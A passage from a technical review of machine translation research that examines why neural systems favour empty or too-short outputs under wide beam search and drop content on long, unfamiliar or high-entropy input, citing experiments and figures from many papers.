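With the widest beam and no correction, 37.3% of the outputs were empty. Widening the beam from 10 to 1,000 lowered BLEU by less than 2 points on sentences of up to ten words, so almost all of the loss came from longer sentences.

The table includes two common corrections. Length normalisation divides the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens *T*:

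$$s(y) = \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{T}$$

In the opening example, the complete translation's log-probability of −7.1 becomes −0.36 per token. The empty translation has only one token, so its score stays at −6.9, and the complete translation now scores much higher. Google's system used a milder correction that divides by $(5+T)^\alpha / 6^\alpha$, where developers choose α to set its strength.

Instead, the word reward adds a constant γ to the score for every token. Murray and Chiang tuned γ on about a thousand sentences, raising it when the outputs were shorter than the references and lowering it when they were longer. With a beam of 10, the best value was 1.20 from French to English but 0.35 from English to French, although both systems had the same design and training data. For Russian to English, it fell from 0.72 to 0.56 as the beam grew from 10 to 1,000. Developers therefore have to tune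 the reward again for each system and beam size.

### Searching for the most probable translation

Even a wide beam covers only a tiny part of the possible outputs. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to identify the most probable translation with certainty. Their method works because a partial translation can only become less probable as it grows.

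1. Run ordinary beam search, and record the probability of its output as the score to beat.
2. Extend one partial translation as far as possible before trying alternatives (a depth-first search), always trying the end-of-sentence token first.
3. Abandon a partial translation as soon as its probability falls below the score to beat, since no continuation can raise it again.
4. Whenever a complete translation has a higher probability than the current best, make that the new score to beat.

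When nothing remains to explore, the best translation found so far is the most probable one. The search is too slow for practical use, but it distinguishes search errors, where the decoder misses the most probable output, from model errors, where the network gives the highest probability to a bad output. Stahlberg and Byrne used the search with a base-size Transformer to translate 2,169 English news sentences into German.

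| Search | BLEU | Length relative to reference | Search errors | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate at a time (greedy) | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model gave the highest probability to an empty translation. Beam search produced good translations only because it missed the most probable output in 57.7% of cases. Increasing the beam size to 100 made the search take ten times as long, and it still missed the most probable output in 53.6% of cases.

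Stahlberg and Byrne also tested three systems from their entry in the 2018 WMT evaluation, to see whether the result depended on the type of network:

| Network | BLEU with beam of 10 | Empty translation most probable |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 28.6 | 47.7% |
| Convolutional (SliceNet) | 28.8 | 41.2% |
| Transformer, base | 30.3 | 51.8% |
| Transformer, big | 31.7 | 25.8% |

The best system had the lowest rate, but it still gave the empty translation the highest probability for a quarter of the sentences. Long sentences were affected most, as expected from the arithmetic. With the base Transformer, the empty translation was the most probable for almost every source sentence of more than 40 tokens.

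When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out empty outputs by requiring each translation to be longer than a quarter of its source sentence, many translations were still only 30% to 50% of the source length. Empty outputs are thus the extreme case of the network's general bias toward short translations.

Fixing the length helped much more. When exact search had to match the length of the beam-search output, both methods scored 37.0 BLEU, so the search errors that remain at a given length have little effect on quality. These tests used only the 48.3% of sentences for which the search finished within a day, which probably explains the higher scores. Exact search scored 37.9 when it had to match the length of the human reference. With length normalisation, it produced outputs of about the right length but scored 36.4, slightly below plain beam search. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that normalisation corrects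 the length but not the underlying fault in the model.

### Training compares tokens, not whole translations

The training data for such systems normally contain no empty translations, so training might be expected to make them extremely improbable. Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016), in *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning*, gave an early formal explanation of why it does not. The difference in log-probability between a correct output $y^+$ and a one-token wrong output $y^-$ has two parts:

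$$\log P(y^+ \mid x) - \log P(y^- \mid x) = \underbrace{\log P(y^+_1 \mid x) - \log P(y^-_1 \mid x)}_{\text{local margin}} + \sum_{t=2}^{T} \log P(y^+_t \mid y^+_1,\dots,y^+_{t-1},x)$$

Training separates the two outputs only at the first token, where they compete for probability. Once the local margin is well above zero, increasing it further hardly improves the training score. But the sum on the right is always negative, and it becomes more negative as the correct output gets longer. In the opening example, the local margin is 6.6 and the sum is −6.8, so the total is −0.2 and the model gives the empty translation a higher probability than the correct one.

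Sountsov and Sarawagi first noticed the bias in a system that suggested chat replies, and tested the explanation on replies from Reddit and film subtitles. In 27% of the wrong Reddit predictions and 21% of the wrong subtitle predictions, the model gave the correct reply a higher probability than the predicted one at the first token where they differed, but a lower probability overall. These rates may not apply to translation, because "How are you?" has far more acceptable replies than most sentences have translations.

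Murray and Chiang describe the same difficulty as a budget. At each step, the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, which researchers call local normalisation. The probability that the network gives the end-of-sentence token at the first step is also the score of an empty translation. Every longer translation has to beat that score, which is fixed before the decoder has written a word.

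Local normalisation cannot be the whole cause, though. The chain rule is exact, so a locally normalised network could in principle represent the correct probability of every translation. Sountsov and Sarawagi accept that unlimited data and capacity would remove the bias. In an artificial task, their network learned the correct ranking without regularisation (a training penalty on large parameter values). With the penalty, it ranked a one-token wrong answer above the correct answer when the latter had more than two tokens. Local normalisation explains why small errors in token probabilities add up without training correcting them, but it does not explain what causes those errors.

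### Is the end-of-sentence token too probable?

The simplest candidate explanation is that the models generally give too much probability to ending the sentence. Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, checked the probabilities of six trained systems. A system is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the tokens to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. The end-of-sentence token was calibrated much worse than other tokens. When one English-to-German recurrent system gave it a probability between 0.90 and 0.95, the sentence should have ended there only 60% of the time.

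Kumar and Sarawagi then adjusted the probabilities without retraining the networks. One part of the adjustment lowers the score of the end-of-sentence token while many source words have received little attention. This resembles the coverage records that others had built into the network. After the adjustment, wider beams reduced translation quality less in five of the six systems. Widening the Transformer's beam from 4 to 12 had lowered its score by 1.2 BLEU points, but the loss was only 0.4 after the adjustment. The adjustment also changed the probabilities of other tokens, so the end-of-sentence token may not account for all of the improvement.

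The Transformer result also counts against the simplest version of the explanation. The recurrent systems gave the end-of-sentence token too much probability, but the Transformer gave it too little, and Transformers have the same problem with empty translations. Both findings can hold because this measure of calibration mainly reflects positions where the network gives the end-of-sentence token substantial probability, usually near the end of a sentence. A probability of 0.001 at the first step has almost no effect on the measure, but it is large enough to make the empty translation the most probable one.

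### Label smoothing and the shared end token

Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) studied that first step in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*. One cause they examined is label smoothing, a common training method that discourages overconfidence. Developers set the target probability for the correct token at 0.9 instead of 1 and spread the remaining 0.1 over the rest of the vocabulary.

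Label smoothing made complete translations less probable, but did not consistently make the empty translation more probable. In German-to-English translation, the average log-probability per token of the reference fell from −0.40 to −0.51. For a 20-token translation, this lowers the total from −8.0 to −10.2. The log-probability of the empty translation fell less, from −8.94 to −9.41, so the empty translation would be less probable than the complete one without smoothing but more probable with it.

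The other cause is that every sentence ends with the same token. The network learns one vector for this token, and training makes that vector match the decoder's state at the ends of millions of sentences. As a result, the network also gives the token some probability at the first position, where it never occurs in the training data. In the German-to-English system, it was almost 4,000 times as probable there as the least likely word.

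Shi and colleagues tested this by giving sentences of different lengths different end tokens. A translation of seven tokens could end only with the token for length seven, and the token for length zero never appeared in training. They translated 200 sentences in each direction with a beam of 512:

| | German–English | English–German | Japanese–Chinese | Chinese–Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, no label smoothing | 43.0% | 42.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
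| Empty, with label smoothing | 52.5% | 52.5% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Empty, with smoothing and separate end tokens | 2.5% | 2.0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Relative length, shared end token | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Relative length, separate end tokens | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Separate end tokens nearly eliminated empty translations, which is strong evidence that the shared token causes them. But the outputs were still 13% to 26% shorter than the references, so the shared token explains empty translations much better than it explains translations that are only too short.

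Empty outputs were much rarer between Chinese and Japanese, where the length of a translation is easier to predict from the length of its source. Shi and colleagues tested this link by removing English–German training pairs with unusual lengths. When they kept only the most common 75% of target lengths for each source length, the rate of empty outputs fell from 42.5% to 20%, and when they kept only the most common 50%, it fell to 1%. If the training translations for sources of the same length vary widely in length, the network gives more probability to stopping at lengths that never occurred in training.

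The importance of label smoothing depends on how thorough the search is. Yan, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Digging Errors in NMT*, used exact search on English-to-German Transformers and found that removing label smoothing reduced the share of empty outputs from 64.7% to 34.9%. Removing it also lowered BLEU with ordinary search from 27.2 to 26.8, so developers had a reason to keep label smoothing. *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) reports that label smoothing usually increased how often the empty translation scored higher than the beam-search output. Networks that can give unlikely tokens a probability of exactly zero had this problem much less often.

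Yan and colleagues nearly eliminated empty outputs without changing the end token. When they added machine translations of the training sentences to the training data, the rate of empty outputs fell to 0.9%. They suspect that the extra data made the network more confident. That could explain the drop, because higher token probabilities help long translations most.

### Would a perfect model have the same problem?

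All these explanations assume that the network's probabilities are wrong. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) argues that even a perfectly trained network could give its highest probability to a useless output, because training data contain rare errors.

Suppose a sentence has 20 equally likely good translations, but a fraction ε of its training examples use one of 10 equally likely bad outputs instead. Each good translation then has probability (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output has probability ε/10, so the good translations are more probable as long as ε is below one third. If a longer text has 2¹⁰⁰ good translations and the same number of bad outputs, each bad output is more probable than any good translation once ε exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. Longer texts have more good translations, so a smaller fraction of bad examples is enough to make a bad output the most probable.

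Yoshida and colleagues found that a Chinese-to-English system gave the empty translation the highest probability for 57.7% of sentences. The probability of the empty translation fell as the source sentence grew longer, but much more slowly than the probability of any single complete translation. They also searched for the best translation of each exact length up to 12 tokens. When the length allowed a full sentence, the results were nearly always fluent and relevant to the source.

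Noise from empty translations cannot explain the results of Shi and colleagues, who removed every pair with an empty side from their English–German data. Truncated translations are harder to remove. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) points out that a network trained on some truncated translations might correctly learn that the most probable output is one word followed by the end-of-sentence token. This could help explain why outputs stayed short even when Shi and colleagues had almost eliminated empty ones, but they did not test it.

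### The dispute over the most probable output

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, object to judging a network by its single most probable output. When a distribution is very spread out, its most probable outcome, called the mode, may not be typical of it. For example, if the mode is the empty translation with a probability of 0.001, non-empty translations have the other 99.9% of the probability.

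To see what was typical, Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 random samples for each source sentence, choosing each token at random according to the network's probabilities until the end-of-sentence token came up. Their systems translated between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. On sentences similar to the training data, the lengths of the samples matched those of human translations reasonably well, whereas beam-search outputs were usually shorter. Between 3% and 33% of the source sentences had at least one empty sample, depending on the system and test set. For those sentences, only about 1.2 of the 1,000 samples were empty on average.

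The distributions were also very flat. For German and English news, 1,000 samples covered only 7% to 9% of the total probability on average, and for more than 40% of the sentences, all 1,000 samples were different. Length bias therefore comes mainly from searching for the most probable output, since the network's probabilities as a whole imply roughly the right length.

A random sample is usually a poor translation, however. On German and English news, single samples averaged 23.6 on METEOR, compared with 37.1 for beam search. Eikema and Aziz propose minimum Bayes risk decoding, which chooses the translation most similar to the others in a set of samples. With *S* samples $y^{(1)}$ to $y^{(S)}$ and a similarity measure *u*, the output is

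$$y^* = \arg\max_{h} \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} u\left(y^{(s)}, h\right)$$

where *h* ranges over the samples themselves. An empty translation has no words in common with any other sample, so it gets a very low score however probable it is.

With 30 samples and METEOR as the similarity measure, this method scored 34.4 on German and English news, still below beam search. For Nepali and Sinhala, where training data were scarce, it scored 26.0, compared with 24.3 for beam search. The test may have favoured the new method, since the outputs were both chosen and scored with METEOR. The method is also slow, because it compares every sample with every other.

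Yan and colleagues found independent evidence that a network's probabilities are unreliable for its most probable translations. When they ranked the ten most probable translations by probability, the ranking agreed with a quality measure no better than chance, though agreement was clearly better than chance for randomly sampled translations.

Eikema and Aziz are right that an empty mode is weak evidence about the average length or quality of the translations a network has learned to produce. But the experiment with separate end tokens shows that the probability of the empty translation was far too high for an output that never occurred in training. Although the error is tiny as a share of total probability, it matters because search looks for the single most probable translation.

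Minimum Bayes risk decoding could also reduce ordinary omissions if most samples contain a detail that one leaves out, but it cannot restore a detail that most samples omit. Eikema and Aziz did not count omissions, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

### Why statistical systems did not collapse

A phrase-based decoder never considers an empty translation, because it has to cover every source word before it can finish. A candidate can be short only if many of its phrase pairs have short target sides. Shi and colleagues describe another safeguard, used in earlier word-based systems, in which the system chose how many target words each source word should produce. An empty translation of a 20-word sentence would then require choosing zero 20 times, and most of those choices would be very improbable.

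These safeguards were not quite enough, and developers also needed the tuned word penalty. Murray and Chiang's word reward restores the same device in a neural system. In a phrase-based system, the reward has to correct only a moderate preference for short phrases, but in a neural system with a wide beam, it may be the only protection against an empty output.

Even so, statistical output could be too short. For the Swiss postal service's texts, it was shorter than the Transformer's output, which was itself shorter than the human translation.

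### Language models

Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact search on language models with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 general instructions instead of sentences to translate. With the basic LLaMA model, the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of the instructions. The rate was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained further to follow instructions. Empty responses were more common for open-ended questions than for those with a single short answer. Translation probably falls between these two types, since a sentence has many good translations but far fewer than an open-ended question has answers.

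The bias is therefore not specific to translation networks, but users of language models may rarely encounter it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) says that beams of 2 to 5 are usually sufficient and that random sampling is more common for open-ended text. In *Salute the Classic* (2024), a version of Llama 2 trained to translate German into English scored 41.6 BLEU with a beam of 5 and 39.2 with sampling. A beam of 5 is too narrow to expose a preference for empty outputs.

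In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) used beam widths of 1 to 7 with the translation system NLLB-200 and the translation language model Tower+, stopping at 7 because of older findings on wide beams. The best width for NLLB-200 varied considerably between target languages. Recent studies of this kind don't use the wide beams at which the bias toward short translations appears, so they cannot show whether the bias has gone.

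Short outputs still occur in practice. *Bridging Scientific Heritage* (2026) compared systems fine-tuned on Arabic and Russian scientific text. The reference translations averaged 9.0 tokens, while the language model Qwen-7B averaged 5.9 and the two encoder-decoder systems, mT5-base and NLLB-1.3B, averaged 6.7 and 6.9. Concise wording alone seems unlikely to explain Qwen-7B's shortfall of a third, but the lengths don't show what was missing, or whether search or training caused the shortfall.

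Another Arabic–Russian comparison suggests that many extreme cases come from weak models. *Benchmarking Arabic–Russian Machine Translation* (2026) found that 48% of the outputs of mT5-small were too short, compared with 0.4% for mT5-large. In the tests by Stahlberg and Byrne and by Yan and colleagues, bigger networks also gave the highest probability to an empty translation less often.

A wider beam can even prevent translations that are too short. *Unfragmenting Nawatl NMT* (2026) reports that a Nawatl translation system sometimes stopped in the middle of a word. The complete form had a better final score, but a beam of 4 discarded it too early. A beam of 8 eliminated all such cases in the test set of short forms. The short outputs were therefore search errors, the opposite of the problem Stahlberg and Byrne found.

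Choosing translations with an automatic quality measure may also introduce a length bias. *Penalizing Length* (2025) examined three sizes of MetricX-24, a neural network that scores translations. For translations from English, the models gave the shorter version the better score in 51.6% to 54.7% of cases on average. The bias was much larger for individual languages, favouring shorter versions in some and longer ones in others. The largest model was no less biased than the smallest. A system that uses such a score to pick among candidates could favour short ones even if its own probabilities were perfect.

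### Short outputs and dropped clauses

Length bias explains an output that is far too short much better than it explains a missing detail in an otherwise normal translation. Length normalisation easily rejects an empty translation, but it can still favour one that omits a single word. Suppose the two candidates are "The doctor did not stop the treatment yesterday." and the same sentence without "yesterday". Counting the full stop and the end-of-sentence token, they have ten and nine tokens. If their log-probabilities are −3.7 and −2.7, their scores per token are −0.37 and −0.30, so the incomplete translation still scores higher. A word reward would have to exceed 1.0 to reverse this, which is more than the values Murray and Chiang obtained by tuning for Russian or German.

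Length corrections do not affect the choice between two equally long candidates. If a translation leaves out a five-word clause but uses five extra words elsewhere, neither correction can distinguish it from a complete translation of the same length. The decoder may also skip a clause in the middle of a sentence and continue with the next, an error that does not involve the end-of-sentence token.

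The omissions that annotators found in real translations were mostly of the smaller kind. In the Dutch comparison, Google's neural system left out only about one word in every seven sentences, which barely changes the average length of the output. Stahlberg and Byrne's beam-search translations matched the references almost exactly in total length, and their total length would be much the same if they contained omissions at the Dutch rate.

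## Under what conditions do neural systems drop content?

Neural systems lose more content when a sentence is very long, when the text is unlike their training data, and when a source word has many possible translations. Incomplete translations in the training data probably add to the problem, but the evidence is indirect. Many of the comparisons with statistical systems come from *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017), which tested phrase-based systems against recurrent networks with attention.

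In that paper, Koehn and Knowles counted the words missing from translations of news text by a neural and a phrase-based German-to-English system with the same BLEU score (34.5). They ran an alignment program on the translations and counted a source word as deleted if the program linked it to nothing. The neural system deleted 3,769 of 64,379 words (5.9%) and the phrase-based system 2,274 (3.5%). The sample is far larger than in the comparisons that relied on annotators. The neural system used a beam of 1, so a wide beam cannot be the cause. However, alignment programs also miss links where a translation is free, and some of the words counted as deleted may have needed no counterpart in English. The figures are therefore probably too high for both systems, and perhaps more so for the neural one if its wording was freer.

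### Long sentences

To test the effect of sentence length, Koehn and Knowles trained a neural and a phrase-based system on 385.7 million English words with their Spanish translations, then grouped news sentences by their number of subword tokens. The neural system had the higher BLEU score up to 60 tokens, after which the phrase-based system did better. The two stayed fairly close until 80 tokens, where the neural system became much worse because its output was too short. Its length ratio was 0.859, compared with 1.024 for the phrase-based system. In a sentence of 80 tokens, that shortfall is about 11 tokens, enough for a whole clause. BLEU's brevity penalty for this ratio is $e^{1-1/0.859}$, or about 0.85, so the short output alone lowered the neural system's score by 15%.

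Studies differ on whether statistical systems overtake neural ones on long sentences. Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena found that statistical systems did better above about 40 words, while Bentivogli and colleagues found the neural system ahead at every length on TED talks. Koehn and Knowles put the crossover at 60 subword tokens, which is closer to the first result than it looks, since 60 subword tokens make fewer than 60 words. The TED result may differ because the longest group of sentences started at only 35 words, and speakers probably produce few sentences as long as the longest ones in the news. In all three studies, neural quality fell faster than statistical quality as sentences got longer.

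*Salute the Classic* repeated the length test in 2024, without a statistical system. It compared a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, fine-tuned to translate German into English, with a Transformer trained on 20 million sentence pairs. The language model had higher BLEU scores on sentences of up to 80 words, except those under 10 words, where it scored slightly lower. On inputs of more than 100 words, the Transformer's score fell steeply, to as low as 0.4 BLEU, while the language model's stayed high. The Transformer therefore shared the weakness of recurrent networks on long input, and the language model largely overcame it. However, a translation can get a high BLEU score even if a detail is missing.

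### Unfamiliar text

When the text comes from a different field than the training data, a neural system may ignore the source sentence altogether. Koehn and Knowles trained neural and phrase-based German-to-English systems on one of five kinds of text (law, medicine, software, the Koran or film subtitles) and tested each system on all five. When the training and test text were of the same kind, the neural systems did better on two kinds and the phrase-based systems on three. When they differed, the phrase-based systems did better in 17 of the 20 combinations, with an average of 6.8 BLEU against 3.9 for the neural systems.

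Phrase-based and neural systems both translated subtitles badly when trained on other kinds of text, but in different ways. For the subtitle *Schaue um dich herum* ("Look around you"), the phrase-based system trained on medical text produced "Schaue by dich around", which is obviously wrong. The neural system trained on software text produced "Switches to paused", and the one trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls". Researchers call such output a hallucination, meaning a translation that is fully or partly fluent but unrelated to the source. A hallucination in effect omits the whole source sentence and adds other content, although a count of omissions may not include it.

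*Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* repeated the comparison with a Transformer trained on medical text. On the other four kinds of text, the Transformer had caught up with the phrase-based system in BLEU (11.7 against 11.8), but the two systems still made different types of error. One of the researchers judged 100 sentences of each kind without knowing which system had translated them. On unfamiliar text, 35% of the Transformer's translations were hallucinations, compared with 4% of the phrase-based ones. On medical text, the rates were 2% and 1%. For a subtitle that meant "But be subtle about it", the Transformer wrote that "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment". The paper attributes such hallucinations partly to the Transformer's lack of a coverage set. If the encoder's vectors are unlike any from training, the decoder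 can ignore them and continue with wording that is common in its training data.

Errors early in the output may make this worse. In training, the decoder always continues a correct translation, but in use it continues its own output, including any mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) found hallucination rates of 33% to 35% on unfamiliar text and 1% to 2% on familiar text. The rate on unfamiliar text fell significantly with minimum risk training, in which the network also learns from complete translations it has produced.

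Language models reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *Salute the Classic*, versions of Llama 2 fine-tuned on one kind of text translated other kinds better than ordinary Transformers did, but a mismatch between the fine-tuning text and the test text could still lower scores by as much as 40 BLEU points. One test sentence meant roughly "You can't help her, except by examining the crime scene now". The version fine-tuned on the Koran left out the crime scene and translated the sentence as "If you do not, you will not be able to help her".

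### Small training sets

Too little training data can have the same effect as unfamiliar text. Koehn and Knowles trained English-to-Spanish systems on fractions of their data, from 1/1024 upwards:

| English words in the training data | BLEU, phrase-based | BLEU, neural |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24.1 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 385.7 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

With the smallest training set, the neural system translated "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" into Spanish meaning "A coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination". With 16 times as much data, its translation meant "Syrian strategy to counter the re-election of Obama", where the only important error is "Syrian" in place of "Republican".

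Much of this failure came from the settings rather than from neural translation itself. Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, adapted a recurrent network to small German–English training sets, mainly by using a smaller subword vocabulary and more dropout. When trained on 100,000 English words, the unadapted network scored 0.0 BLEU, the phrase-based system 15.9 and the adapted network 16.6. With 3.2 million words, the adapted network scored 32.8 and the phrase-based system 26.6. These results remove the main evidence that neural systems need tens of millions of words to compete, but Sennrich and Zhang did not report how much content each system left out.

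Once a system has a reasonable amount of data, adding more seems to reduce omission only slightly. Poncelas, Popović and colleagues (2019), in *Combining SMT and NMT Back-Translated Data for Efficient NMT*, ran an automatic error classifier on German-to-English neural output. As the training data grew from 1 million to 4 million sentence pairs, the omission rate fell from 12.0 to 11.2 and the mistranslation rate from 29.1 to 27.6. The classifier compares the output with a single human translation, so many of the differences it counted as errors were probably harmless.

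For language models, more fine-tuning data can even make translation worse. In *Salute the Classic*, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 translated German best after fine-tuning on 100,000 sentence pairs, and millions more lowered the quality. The model had presumably learned most of what it needed from ordinary text before fine-tuning. Translation of Hebrew, which was almost absent from that text, still improved with more sentence pairs.

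### Words with many possible translations

A system may translate one word in an ordinary sentence and drop the next, which length and unfamiliar text do not explain. In *Addressing the Under-Translation Problem from the Entropy Perspective*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2019) looked for the kinds of word most likely to be dropped. They give a Chinese sentence in which the true, the good and the beautiful defeat "the false, the bad and the ugly". Of the last three, the neural translation included only "the ugly", although all three Chinese words have the same role in the sentence.

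The difference they found was in translation entropy, a measure of how uncertain a word's translation is. If a source word $s$ has $K$ possible translations with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_K$, its entropy is

$$E(s) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

A word with only one translation has an entropy of 0. With logarithms to base 2, a word with two equally likely translations has an entropy of 1, and a word with four has an entropy of −4 × 0.25 × log₂ 0.25 = 2. If one of the four has a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the entropy falls to 1.36. German *gestern* would have a very low entropy because it is nearly always "yesterday", while *abgebrochen* can be "stopped", "broken off", "cancelled" or "aborted". In the Chinese sentence, the dropped words for "false" and "bad" had entropies of 5.84 and 6.02, and the word for "ugly" had 4.26.

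Zhao and colleagues trained two recurrent systems and a Transformer on 2.1 million Chinese–English sentence pairs. Five annotators marked the missing content words in 800 translations, and an alignment program did the same for 400,000. In all three systems, by both methods, words with higher entropy were missing more often. The manual check matters because the automatic one is partly circular. A word that the alignment program handles badly will seem to have many translations and is also more likely to be left without a link.

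The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that lowered the entropy. For each word with an entropy above 4, Zhao and colleagues replaced all its translations in a copy of the training data with one special token, giving the word a single translation. Their best system translated into text containing these tokens in a first pass, then chose an English word for each token in a second. The table gives the percentage of source words missing from translations of 200 sentences.

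| System | All words | High-entropy words | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 5.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| Recurrent with coverage record | 4.3 | 7.1 | 3.3 |
| Recurrent with two passes | 4.1 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Transformer | 4.6 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| Transformer with two passes | 3.8 | 4.7 | 3.4 |

The two-pass method reduced omissions of high-entropy words by about 40% in both networks and hardly affected other words, so uncertainty itself probably causes some of the omissions. The coverage record of Tu and colleagues slightly reduced omissions in both groups of words. Entropy explains only part of the problem. High-entropy words made up about 27% of the text and 44% of the recurrent system's omissions, so more than half of the missing words had fairly predictable translations. The experiment did not include a statistical system.

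### Why search prefers to skip uncertain words

If a word has ten equally good translations, each can have a probability of at most 0.1, and any complete translation has to include one of these improbable tokens. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Addressing the Under-Translation Problem from the Perspective of Decoding Objective*, worked out when skipping them pays off. Suppose a translation consists of a long first part $y_{\text{pre}}$ and a short last part $y_{\text{last}}$, and the decoder divides log-probabilities by length to the power α. The complete translation then beats the one that stops after the first part if, approximately,

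$$\frac{\log P(y_{\text{last}} \mid x, y_{\text{pre}})}{|y_{\text{last}}|} > \alpha\,\frac{\log P(y_{\text{pre}} \mid x)}{|y_{\text{pre}}|} + \frac{\log P(\text{end} \mid x, y_{\text{pre}})}{|y_{\text{last}}|}$$

The left side is the average log-probability per token of the last part. The first term on the right is the same average for the first part, and the second is the log-probability of ending the output too early, spread over the tokens that would be missing.

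With α = 1, suppose the first part of a translation has an average log-probability of −0.3 per token, and the last part has ten tokens that average −0.8 because its words are hard to predict. The complete translation scores higher only if the log-probability of ending early is below −5, a probability below 0.7%. If the last part has twenty such tokens, the limit is −10, or about 0.005%. The more a translation leaves out, the lower the probability of stopping early has to be. In tests with an artificial language, Shao and colleagues found that the network did give stopping a lower probability when more was missing, but not low enough.

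The researchers also tested a real system, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fine-tuned to translate Chinese into English. It omitted content in 29 of 300 sentences (9.7%). Of these omissions, 14 were in the last few words, 12 in the middle and 3 in the first few words. When the researchers penalised candidates that ended without a clear preference for the end-of-sentence token, the rate fell to 6.7%. The penalty repaired six omissions at the end and three in the middle, which fits the explanation. But they tested the link with entropy only in the artificial language, so it remains unconfirmed for language models.

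### Rare words

Koehn and Knowles found that neural and phrase-based systems both deleted very rare and very frequent words more often than those in between, and that the neural system deleted more at every frequency. Verbs and adjectives were deleted more often than nouns. But the neural system did better on words that had never occurred in training, translating 60.1% of them correctly, compared with 53.2% for the phrase-based system, because it could build them from subwords.

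*Salute the Classic* repeated this analysis and concluded that language models tend to omit rare words. Its figures for the 7-billion-parameter model give this little support. The model deleted 13.5% of words in one group of rare words, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary Transformer, but that group contained only 28 different words. It deleted more than the Transformer in only 2 of 19 frequency groups, and for the most common words it deleted 4.6%, compared with the Transformer's 12.1%. The evidence is better for the 13-billion-parameter model, which deleted more than the Transformer in five of the six rarest groups, though these contained only 209 different words in all.

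### Errors in the training data

Developers collect much of their training data from websites, where many supposed translations are wrong. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, checked 200 German–English sentence pairs from one such collection and found only 23% acceptable. In 41%, the two sentences were not translations of each other. They then added various kinds of faulty data to a clean training set, in an amount equal to the clean data, and measured the change in BLEU:

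| Added data | Neural | Phrase-based |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web data | −9.9 | +1.2 |
| German sentences "translated" as themselves | −24.0 | −2.9 |
| German sentences with French translations | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Sentences paired with the wrong translations | −1.9 | −0.6 |
| German words in random order | −1.7 | −0.3 |
| English words in random order | −1.1 | −1.1 |

Untranslated copies did by far the most harm to the neural system. Adding copies equal to 5% of the clean data lowered its score from 27.2 to 17.6. At 20%, it returned 60% of the test sentences unchanged, while the phrase-based system returned at most one sentence unchanged.

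Wrong translations in the training data did surprisingly little damage, probably because random pairs give a network nothing consistent to learn, whereas copying the source is a simple rule. Leaving words out is also a simple pattern, so incomplete translations could be more harmful than wrong ones. Khayrallah and Koehn did not test incomplete translations. Missing words are also harder for a reader to notice than a sentence left in German.

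*Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) mentions partial translations as a common fault of web data, but its experiments also concern copies of the source sentence, which made up 1.1% to 2.0% of the training pairs in two standard WMT collections. The network gave a low probability to starting a copy, but after about three copied tokens it was almost certain to continue. As with empty translations, a wide beam is more likely to keep the improbable first token. With 1% of copies added to clean training data, a system with a beam of 20 lost 3.3 BLEU points.

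Koehn and Knowles tested neural systems in eight language directions and found that the best beam width ranged from 4 to about 30, and mostly from 30 to 50 with length normalisation. Wider beams lowered quality, mainly because of length bias, the tendency to favour shorter translations. In statistical systems, a wider beam usually helps or makes no difference. Ott and colleagues greatly reduced the loss in neural systems by removing poor sentence pairs from the training data and discarding candidates that copied the source.

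### How incomplete translations could teach omission

Human translators often leave out a word on purpose. If the previous sentence has already mentioned the day, a translator may omit "yesterday", and a network trained on that sentence pair learns to predict a full stop where "yesterday" could have been. Without the surrounding text, the network cannot distinguish omissions that the context justifies from those it does not.

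Occasional omissions in the training data do not necessarily cause omissions in the output. Ott and colleagues replaced certain words in the training data with one of two substitutes, in known proportions. Random samples from the trained network closely matched those proportions, but beam search used the more common substitute too often. If translators omit *gestern* 30% of the time and write "yesterday" the other 70%, beam search should therefore nearly always produce "yesterday".

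The outcome changes if the word has many translations. Suppose translators also omit *allerdings* 30% of the time, but otherwise choose equally often between "however", "though", "admittedly", "but" and "still". Each of these then has a probability of 14%, so omission is the most probable choice even though 70% of translators translated the word. High entropy and incomplete translations may therefore together cause omissions that neither would cause alone. The same proportions would affect a phrase table, so statistical systems could also learn to omit such words, but only within a phrase.

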